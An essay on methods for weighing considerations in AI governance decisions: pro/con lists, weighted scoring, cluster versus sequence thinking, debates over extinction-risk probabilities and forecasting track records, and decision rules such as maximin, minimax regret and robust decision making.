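Counting pros and cons fails even when all of them are independent. Suppose a policy has three possible benefits, each with a 50% chance of being worth 2, and one possible drawback, a 5% chance of losing 100. The expected gain from the benefits is 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3, and the expected loss from the drawback is 0.05 × 100 = 5. The policy is bad, even though its benefits outnumber its drawbacks three to one and it will probably turn out well.

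Benjamin Franklin's 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley, who had asked for advice on an important decision, describes a better method. Franklin divided a sheet of paper into two columns, headed Pro and Con, and wrote down reasons as they occurred to him over three or four days. He then estimated their weights and struck out reasons that seemed to balance, such as one pro against one equal con, or one pro against two weaker cons. The remaining reasons showed which side was stronger, and if nothing important came up in another day or two, he decided accordingly. He called this "Moral or Prudential Algebra".

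Franklin's explanation of why decisions are hard still seems right. People don't have all the reasons in mind at once, so they lean one way one day and the other way the next. His method deals with that, lets one reason outweigh several, and needs no numbers.

But striking out reasons hides how large they were. Suppose an analyst strikes out "regulators get earlier warning" against "companies look less hard for faults", and the only reason left in favour of the reporting rule is that officials would get to know people at each company. If the two reasons struck out are each worth about 50 and the analyst can judge them only to within 10, a leftover reason worth 1 is too small to decide the matter, so it is worth going back to the largest pair before deciding. Franklin's method also relies on the reasons being separate, so the analyst should merge overlapping ones first.

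### Scoring options on several criteria

Many organisations use scores to compare more than two options. They choose criteria, score each option on each criterion, multiply each score by a weight for that criterion's importance, and add up the results for each option. This makes people consider every option on every criterion, and colleagues can see where they disagree. But the totals depend on how the organisation sets the scales.

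Suppose a ministry scores its options on each criterion, giving 5 to the best, 1 to the worst and proportional scores to those in between, and weights the criteria equally.

| Option | Incidents prevented a year | Annual cost | Score with two options | Score with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 10 | £90 million | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 4.2 = 9.2 |
| Reporting rule | 6 | £30 million | 1 + 5 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
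| Permanent inspectors | 8 | £330 million | – | 3 + 1 = 4 |

Licensing and the reporting rule score equally until somebody adds permanent inspectors as an option. Inspectors prevent fewer incidents than licensing at more than three times the cost, but including them widens the cost scale, which makes the difference between £30 million and £90 million look small. Licensing then scores much higher than the reporting rule. The ministry would do better to compare those two options directly. Licensing prevents four more incidents for another £60 million, so the ministry has to decide whether preventing each additional incident is worth £15 million.

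Scoring also makes it easy to count the same thing twice. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil-liberties groups objected. The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, which produced three criteria: stopping a person from firing back, avoiding serious injury and avoiding harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the available bullets on each one. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted the criteria equally. But the ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost the same, because both depended on how deeply a bullet penetrates. Equal weights therefore gave penetration about two thirds of the total weight.

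The exercise still identified a bullet that stopped people better than the old one and injured them less, and the city adopted it. It probably succeeded in large part because it separated what a bullet should do from what each bullet does, two questions that both sides had been arguing about at once.

### When simple sums beat experts

The Denver case appears in the best-known defence of simple scoring, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* by the psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979). Dawes compared experts' predictions with equally weighted sums of the factors, and with regression, a statistical method that calculates the best weights from past cases. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

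| What people predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Professors' later ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

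Equal weights beat the average judge every time and regression three times out of four. Some of the samples were small (the admissions committee's 0.19 is based on 23 students), but Dawes knew of no study in which experts had outperformed a statistical formula that used the same information.

Dawes argues that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the individual features they had recorded did. Exact weights often matter little, because different weightings of the same factors tend to rank cases similarly. For example, if two factors are uncorrelated, a total that gives double weight to the first has a correlation of 0.80 with a total that gives double weight to the second.

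One of Dawes's formulas predicted couples' happiness by subtracting how often they argued from how often they had sex. Harford's column *The surprising power of simple predictions* (2026) retells his results, so treating it as further evidence for the formula would count those results twice.

AI governance rarely meets the conditions for this method. People need to know which way each factor points, and the experts and superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study sometimes disagreed even about that. Each factor must also point the same way regardless of the others, but greater capability may count for or against publishing a model, depending on whether its safeguards hold.

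The bigger problem is the lack of outcome data. Dawes was willing to use equal weights even where nobody can measure success, but the evidence that they beat experts comes from cases where somebody did. Nobody has records of 90 licensing schemes and how many catastrophes each prevented, so nobody can show that a simple sum would predict the next scheme's success more accurately than an expert would. The method is better suited to routine work. An agency that receives thousands of incident reports a year could score them on a few factors, investigate the highest-scoring first, and later check whether the scores matched how serious the incidents were.

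### Sequence thinking and cluster thinking

In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described two ways to make decisions. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the decision, makes a best guess at each question in it, and accepts the resulting conclusion. In cluster thinking, the person considers the decision from several perspectives, works out which option is best from each, and weighs these conclusions against each other. They limit the weight of uncertain perspectives, even those that imply very high stakes.

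Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might help humanity colonise space. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar. She halves the vaccine figure twice, once for optimistic evidence and once for possible incompetence, leaving a quarter. She cuts the space figure by 95% for uncertainty, 75% for possible incompetence, 80% because experts prefer the vaccines and 95% because such charities have a worse record, leaving 1 part in 8,000. She still favours the space charity if its original figure was more than 2,000 times the vaccine charity's, which it easily could be if space might one day hold trillions of people.

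A cluster thinker can use the same facts and choose the vaccines, because they have a fairly reliable estimate, a better organisation, expert support and a good record in their favour. The space charity has only one enormous and very uncertain estimate.

The two methods differ because only cluster thinking caps the weight of an uncertain perspective. Under cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as important. "Uncertain" here means that more information or thought might well change the conclusion, not that the conclusion is improbable. According to *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990), Keynes made the same distinction when he warned against giving great weight to matters that are "very uncertain". If a calculation is reliable enough, both methods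 follow it.

Karnofsky gives several reasons for the cap. One bad guess can ruin a long chain, and people tend to forget conditions that a plan needs, which makes unusual plans look better than they are. (Soares complained that Carlsmith's chain of premises erred the other way, so the direction of this bias depends on what the chain is meant to prove.) Successful forecasting systems combine several models, and if one component gave an answer ten billion times larger than the others, the programmers would look for a bug. A drunk person with a clever argument for jumping off a roof can't protect themselves by guessing how far to discount the argument, because the guess comes from the same impaired mind, but a firm limit on strange arguments would protect them. Such a limit also makes it harder to justify obvious harm now by pointing to speculative benefits later. Finally, an action's main effects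 may be ones nobody has thought of, and Karnofsky thinks expert opinion and ordinary morality are often good guides to those.

A mathematical version averages the models' estimates, weighting each by 1 ÷ (its uncertainty)². Suppose a reliable model estimates a policy's value at 10, give or take 1, and a speculative one estimates it at 100, give or take 100. The average is 10.009. If the speculative estimate is instead 10,000, give or take 10,000, the average is 10.0001, so the larger estimate has less influence.

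This result depends on treating the models as independent measurements of the same thing. If they are rival theories and only one can be true, a person should weight each by its probability. Even a 1% credence in the theory that gives 10,000 then brings the expected value to 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 110. Owen Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the post, called these the two natural approaches and said neither can be exactly right. The mathematics therefore supports a cap only for someone who already treats the models as independent measurements. Cotton-Barratt advised treating wildly different answers as a reason to recheck the assumptions.

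Karnofsky nevertheless thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it produces ideas that conventional opinion would suppress and its explicit steps let other people find the mistakes. People who rely on it ask naive questions at first but eventually understand a subject better. Karnofsky initially resisted several arguments, including the case for worrying about global catastrophes, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He later found that their supporters had researched them more thoroughly than he realised. He recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for the final choice.

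Commenters raised serious objections to the cap. Robert Wiblin imagined scoring a space charity 5 out of 5 for potential impact, then discovering that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. The score would still be 5, so the decision would not change. He suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its worst failures happen when the stakes are highest. Karnofsky disagreed and replied that an ideal reasoner might also leave the decision unchanged.

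Nick Beckstead, formerly of GiveWell, objected that "it would be weird", "it would be rude" and "it's against company policy" should not outweigh a vague worry about causing a nuclear meltdown. His objection matters a great deal in AI governance because the worst outcomes there are also the most speculative. An argument that licensing would cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million implies 8,000 lives saved on average, but a strict cap on each argument's weight would make it count no more than a similar argument about eight lives. It seems better to give arguments more weight when more is at stake, and to demand more evidence as the stakes rise. This is close to Karnofsky's advice to reduce the uncertainty in an argument instead of repeating how much is at stake.

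### One strong argument or many weak ones

Odds can help an analyst choose between relying on one strong argument and relying on many weak ones. Suppose she finds an apparently airtight argument that licensing would reduce accidents, but thinks there is a 5% chance that she would have met an equally convincing argument if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. Ten independent arguments with a ratio of only 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 58, and a hidden mistake in one would leave the other nine intact.

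But the ten arguments are fragile in a different way. If the analyst has slightly overrated them all, and each really multiplies the odds by only 1.1, together they multiply the odds by only about 2.6. They may also share an assumption, for example that the licensing agency will be competent. And someone who looks for ten arguments for licensing will find them whether or not it works. Many weak arguments are therefore most persuasive when they come from different people using different methods, and when the analyst has searched equally hard for opposing arguments.

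Having many weak arguments can also make it easier to avoid admitting a mistake. Helen Toner commented on Karnofsky's post that cluster thinking can look very like rationalisation, in which a person who loses one argument produces another. Beckstead worried about this in his own thinking, since someone with ten arguments can easily dismiss the loss of any one. His remedy was to re-examine the other nine whenever one was badly weakened. An analyst can make this easier by writing down beforehand how much each argument contributes, then lowering the total when one fails.

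Some people in recent discussions of AI strategy have used "sequence thinking" to mean relying on an oversimplified story. In one version, the sequence thinker decides that good AI policy is useless unless technical safety research succeeds, while the cluster thinker sees that policy might matter most if the research fails. Critics object that this changes the meaning of the terms, because someone who sees how policy would help if the research fails can add that to a single model and still be using sequence thinking. They also doubt that anyone has shown that sequence thinkers make this mistake more often than other people. Before two analysts blame a disagreement on their styles of thinking, they should check whether one of them has left something out.

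## Should the weights be stated as probabilities?

Combining considerations by odds or expected value requires numbers, and in AI governance those numbers are often judgements. Few people object when an analyst guesses how many staff an agency will need, but people do object to estimates of "p(doom)", the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a worried group put the chance of extinction at 25% and a sceptical group put it at 0.1%. A government that wanted to use a single probability would first have to choose between estimates that differ by a factor of 250.

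### The case against

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not use such probabilities at all. They republished the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in 2026 because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, anyone would ask for evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor think people forget to ask for it when the subject is AI, because most risk figures they see come from a tested method.

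Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. A government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and they hold that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a ministry bans companies from publishing model weights, the people who lose by the ban can fairly ask why, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't answer them unless the forecaster can explain it.

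One way to explain a probability is to point to past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of a reference class, which is a group of similar drivers. Choosing the class always takes some intuition, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

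A forecaster could instead rely on a model. Nobody has observed a giant asteroid impact, but astronomers can estimate the risk because they have seen thousands of small ones and know how frequency falls with size. Models of AI progress have weaker foundations. Several assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, and even if that is right, it doesn't help estimate the risk of losing control of AI.

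The remaining basis for a probability is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor draw on the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, with a quarter of the experts at 0.25% or less and a quarter at 12% or more. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. Their written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone could offer, for example that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to help its computers run.

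Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions can't show whom to trust about rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of getting the better logarithmic score, a standard measure that heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

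This overstates the problem. Most of those forecasts are needed only to average out the luck of facing different questions. If both forecasters answer the same questions, about 100,000 are enough, and only the thousand or so with a true probability below 1% affect the comparison. The forecaster with the 1% floor expects ten events among those, and about five happen. But nobody has scored forecasters on a thousand rare events involving AI, and skill at rare events in other fields may not carry over, so the practical conclusion still holds.

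The essay also gives reasons why the estimates may be too high, such as that people who think AI could end the world are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons for underestimation, because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people. One reader replied beneath the essay that uncertainty applies to both sides. The essay says that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk, and that claim has no reference class or tested model behind it either. The reply seems right, and it means that opponents of restriction also have to give reasons.

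These objections don't extend to forecasting in general. Narayanan and Kapoor write that numbers usually improve a forecast, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI. They support forecasts of AI's performance on tests and of its effects on jobs or military spending, where forecasters can build up a track record. But they warn that a question's definitions can make its forecast less useful. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought policymakers could learn little from it, because the question defined intelligence by graduate exams.

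### The case for

The alternative to a number is usually a word, and people interpret the same words very differently. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and was startled to learn that an official had taken the phrase to mean something much lower. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

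Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed about 1,700 people for *If You Say Something Is “Likely,” How Likely Do People Think It Is?* (2018), and readings of "real possibility" again ran from about 20% to 80%. A minister told there is a real possibility of a model theft this year could therefore think the theft unlikely or expect it.

Expressing probabilities in words also loses information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts about world politics into categories like those intelligence agencies use. The rounded forecasts were consistently less accurate. Those questions resolved fairly soon and the forecasters had plenty of evidence, so the result doesn't show that anyone can tell a 3% risk of extinction from a 5% one.

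Stating weights as probabilities makes disagreements easier to find. Two of Carlsmith's reviewers gave 0.1% and 75% on the difficulty of making AI safe, but in prose they might both have written that the problem "could prove difficult". People can also score probabilities once the outcome is known. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that forecasts create accountability because they show who consistently predicts AI progress correctly.

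Finally, a decision implies a judgement about the probability even if the people making it refuse to state one. Suppose a licensing scheme costs £1 billion a year and would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing £1 trillion. The scheme pays for itself if that chance is above 0.2% (0.5 × 0.002 × £1 trillion = £1 billion). A minister who accepts those figures, cares only about the costs and rejects the scheme is acting as though the chance is at most 0.2%. But this gives only an upper limit. A minister might also reject the scheme because the evidence is too poor to justify coercing anybody, which is Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

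The theory of subjective probability doesn't answer their demand for reasons either. As the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* explains, it requires only that a person's degrees of belief be consistent with one another, so someone at 0.1% and someone at 90% can both comply. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. The two sides disagree mainly about whether a government may act on a number that nobody can justify to a sceptic. Katja Grace, in *How do we make uncertainty usable*, thinks it wrong to dismiss subjective estimates, but suggests looking for figures that the ordinary processes of risk regulation would accept.

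### How the forecasts turned out

The 2022 tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of its 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. On three tests of language models, the experts gave the actual results probabilities of 21.4% (mathematics), 25% (general knowledge) and 43.5% (reading). The superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

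On all four questions, the experts gave what happened a higher probability than the forecasters did. Multiplying the ratios of their probabilities (2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7) gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI. But all four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. The forecasters also expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

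The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The median of everyone's forecasts was far more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. Individuals failed to beat two mechanical rules, one that always predicted no change and one that always predicted that the current trend would continue.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has surveyed people about AI since 2025. It began with more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd is on the panel and was more bullish than most on the two tests in the table. The row on long tasks comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's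 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
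| Longest software tasks AI completes 80% of the time, by the hours they take a person, end of 2026 | 3.4 (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters) | 3.1 by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The errors are all in the same direction. Mathematics was the biggest surprise. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these problems. The panel's forecast is consistent with this, but Todd had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

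Todd chose which forecasts to revisit, and the forecasters did better in other comparisons. Most of them correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment yet. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in another survey was right or fairly close on four tests and 20 percentage points too low on a fifth, which measures hacking skills.

The panel's long-range views have changed only a little. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, experts' average forecast of AI's importance by 2040, on a ten-point scale, rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The median expert still expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it comes this century.

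The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved much further. It publishes regular forecasts of when AI will take over AI research. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project's dates barely changed in the next update. In the "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development a good deal. They also put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Until that update, even the author with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance that AI able to replace the best researchers would arrive before 2029.

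Their main reason was evidence that AI is already speeding up research at one company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, a leading AI developer. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's wide uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and notes that one well-informed forecaster had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

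A sudden change of a year or more in a forecast can be the right response to a large surprise rather than a sign of instability. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks the evidence shouldn't have been so surprising, because the companies had been saying much the same thing for months. Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

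Outsiders have a harder time judging. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, on the grounds that it would help competitors. People who shortened their forecasts after reading METR's report are all relying on one source, so an analyst shouldn't count each of them as a separate reason to expect rapid progress. A government that acted on the new dates could cite published test scores but not the evidence Anthropic withheld, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about reasons that can't be examined applies fully to that evidence.

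### From short-term accuracy to unprecedented events

The correlations between participants' short-term accuracy in the tournament and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose long-term views to trust, which the organisers had hoped to learn. This is only weak evidence that the optimists and pessimists about AI are equally reliable, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. People could do well on those questions by expecting little to change, which doesn't help in judging something unprecedented.

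A record on AI progress is more relevant, but only to part of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked the panel about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If we assume for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities, someone who thinks rapid progress is 20% likely gets an overall risk of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. If the recent surprises persuade them that it is 60% likely, their estimate rises to 6.8%.

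The surprises justify the move from 20% towards 60%, and people who predicted the progress deserve some trust about what comes next. The 10% and the 2% are as untested as before, because they depend on whether advanced AI would escape control, how people would use it and how governments would react. Nobody has a track record of predicting these things for systems that do not exist yet.

Smaller disasters would supply some evidence about how safeguards fail and how governments respond. The median expert on the panel gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gives 70%. But estimating the chance of extinction from such an event would still require a large extrapolation. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line through deaths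 from AI so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but would reflect today's technology rather than the systems people fear.

Analysts should put numbers on most of the claims inside a policy question, such as how soon a capability will arrive or whether companies will comply with a rule. An estimate of extinction risk is useful for showing what someone thinks and where people disagree, but it isn't enough by itself to justify either imposing a costly restriction or dismissing one.

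### What to write beside the number

An analyst can make a number more useful by giving a range and saying what would push the answer towards either end. In *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives AI a 25% chance of being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He says that AI speeding up its own development would bring the date forward, while a shortage of computing power would push it back. A reader who knows more about chip supply can then adjust the forecast without rejecting all of it.

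A single probability also may not show how much the expert doesn't know. Lohn suggests dividing it into certainty that an event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance, which add up to 1. An expert who says 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which implies a great deal of knowledge. Another might mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, because the evidence is three to one against but there is hardly any of it. Like an imprecise credence, this division shows policymakers that the second expert knows almost nothing. The division is itself a guess, so it may be more practical to follow Lohn's simpler advice and ask any expert who gives a probability to rate the strength of the evidence for and against the event separately.

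Conditional forecasts, like the panel's 2% and 10%, separate a dispute about how fast AI will advance from a dispute about how dangerous it would be, but they don't show what a policy would achieve. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that people asking "if X, how likely is Y?" usually want to know whether X would *cause* Y. For example, rapid progress might be more likely if governments are careless, and carelessness would also raise the risk. Slowing AI by law would then cut the risk by less than the panel's figures suggest.

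The wording matters as much for a number as for a phrase. An early question to the panel asked what share of its members would later agree that AI progress had matched a given scenario, and the report presented the answers as the probability of the scenario. The two can differ greatly, because someone who expects 20% of the panel to choose "rapid" may be almost sure that progress won't be rapid. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal explains the problem and notes that the institute had already corrected its description but maintained that the main findings stood.

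A forecast with explicit assumptions can be useful even when it is wrong. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" predicted human-level AI in about the 2050s, based on stated assumptions about how much computation it would need and how fast the supply would grow. The date now looks about 20 years too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes how later analysts could compare the assumptions in a successor model with real data for 2020 to 2025 and keep the parts that held up. They could have learned little from the date alone except that it was wrong.

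Luke Muehlhauser's "Reasoning Transparency" (2017), written for Open Philanthropy, turns this into advice for ordinary reports. Muehlhauser asks writers to open with a summary of their main conclusions, show which considerations matter most to those conclusions, and say how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it. The support might be a careful study of the evidence, a quick skim, an expert opinion the writer can't assess, or a general impression. Writers tend to leave this out because it can make their work look weak, but readers need it to know which claims to check.

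Here is a sentence from an imaginary report on licensing, written badly:

> Experts believe there is a serious risk that licensing would drive AI research abroad.

And written well:

> I think there is about a 25% chance (I could defend anything from 10% to 45%) that at least one of our five largest developers would move most of its model training abroad within three years of a licensing law. I think this mainly because lawyers at two of them told me so, but both companies oppose the law, and I have not checked what happened when other industries faced similar rules.

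The second version is clumsy, but the reader can now see that the warning comes from two interested parties, and that someone could improve the estimate by looking up what happened in other industries. A report written entirely this way would be unreadable, so it is worth doing only for claims the conclusion depends on.

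## How can a policy be chosen when the probabilities cannot be settled?

A minister who has read two estimates of extinction risk that differ by a factor of 250 still has to decide whether to sign a bill. One option is to use a decision rule that doesn't require probabilities. There are several such rules, and they can lead to different policies given the same facts.

### One table, several answers

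The figures below are invented. They give the value of three policies in three possible futures, on a scale where 0 is roughly how things stand today and −20 is a disaster.

| Policy | Mild risk | Moderate risk | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 10 | 0 | −20 |
| Disclosure duty | 8 | 4 | −6 |
| Licence | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Having no new rule works best if AI turns out to be fairly safe, and very badly if it doesn't. A licence prevents the disaster but gives up most of the benefits of a safe technology. A disclosure duty, which makes companies report what they know about their models' dangers, imposes little burden but gives only partial protection.

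Maximin, the most cautious rule, selects the policy with the best worst-case result. The worst results are −20, −6 and 0, so it selects the licence. Nothing else in the table affects the choice. If the licence were worth −5.9 in all three futures, maximin would still rank it above the disclosure duty, although the licence would be 13.9 worse in the mild future, 9.9 worse in the moderate one and only 0.1 better in the severe one.

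Minimax regret is a less extreme rule. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between what it yields there and what the best available policy would have yielded. The rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the futures considered is smallest.

| Policy | Regret if mild | Regret if moderate | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new rule | 0 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
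| Disclosure duty | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Licence | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The disclosure duty wins, because it is never very far from the best choice.

Anyone who prefers to maximise expected value can justify all three policies by varying the probabilities.

| Chance of mild, moderate and severe risk | No new rule | Disclosure duty | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 8%, 2% | **8.6** | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 4.0 | **5.4** | 2.7 |
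| A third each | −3.3 | 2.0 | **2.3** |

When the probabilities cannot be settled, it helps to ask how far they would have to move to change the choice. Suppose everyone accepts a 30% chance of moderate risk and disagrees only about how to divide the remaining 70%. Having no new rule is best if the chance of severe risk is below 1.25%, the disclosure duty is best between 1.25% and 32.5%, and the licence is best above 32.5%. Someone who puts the chance of severe risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 30% can therefore both vote for the disclosure duty.

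Now suppose somebody proposes a ban on developing more capable models, worth 0 if the risk is mild or moderate and 5 if it is severe. The ban does better than anything else in the severe future, so the other policies have more to regret there. The largest regrets become 25 for no new rule, 11 for the disclosure duty, 8 for the licence and 10 for the ban. Minimax regret now picks the licence, although the ban itself loses and neither of the two leading policies has changed. A lobbyist who wanted a licence could get one by proposing a ban that nobody would vote for. (Maximin has a different difficulty with the ban. Its worst result is 0, the same as the licence's, so the rule can't choose between them.)

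Another approach, robust satisficing, is to decide what counts as good enough and pick the policy that meets this standard in the widest range of futures. If a result of 0 or more is good enough, the licence passes in all three futures, while the disclosure duty and having no new rule pass in two. If the standard is 4, the disclosure duty passes in two futures and the others in one. Adding the ban doesn't change these counts. But someone has to set the standard, and it can't be derived from the table.

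### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, focuses less on the final rule for choosing a policy and more on finding out when each policy would fail. It grew out of an argument at RAND about computer models of war. When Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, colleagues who distrusted the models challenged the modelers to predict the war while the British fleet was still at sea. The modelers declined, saying their models provided insight, not predictions. Lempert argues that a model can be useful even if nobody trusts its predictions, because it can show which assumptions a plan depends on.

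The people involved first frame the decision by listing the policies they could adopt, the results they care about, the uncertainties they can't control, and how they think these are connected. For the disclosure duty, the uncertainties might include how quickly companies notice faults, how honestly they report them, how long the agency takes to act and how soon rivals abroad catch up.

Next, analysts build a computer model of these connections and run every policy through many futures, each with a different combination of assumptions. They don't say how likely each future is. They aim for variety and include futures that some participants consider absurd and others expect.

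The third step is to look for what the failures have in common. Suppose the disclosure duty leads to unacceptable harm in 500 of 2,000 futures. A search program finds that 400 of these failures are among the 600 futures in which companies take more than three months to notice a fault *and* the agency takes more than six months to act. These two conditions cover 80% of the failures, and two thirds of the futures that meet them are failures. Knowing this is much more useful to a minister than knowing the overall failure rate of 25%, which only reflects which futures the analysts happened to include.

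The participants then revise the policy. They might let the agency suspend a model for 30 days while it investigates, test the revised policy against the same futures, and find that most of the remaining failures involve stolen models. They repeat this until the changes stop helping or cost too much, then compare the remaining options. Lempert hopes that working through these steps together can repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public. People may agree that a plan has a weakness even if they would never agree on a forecast.

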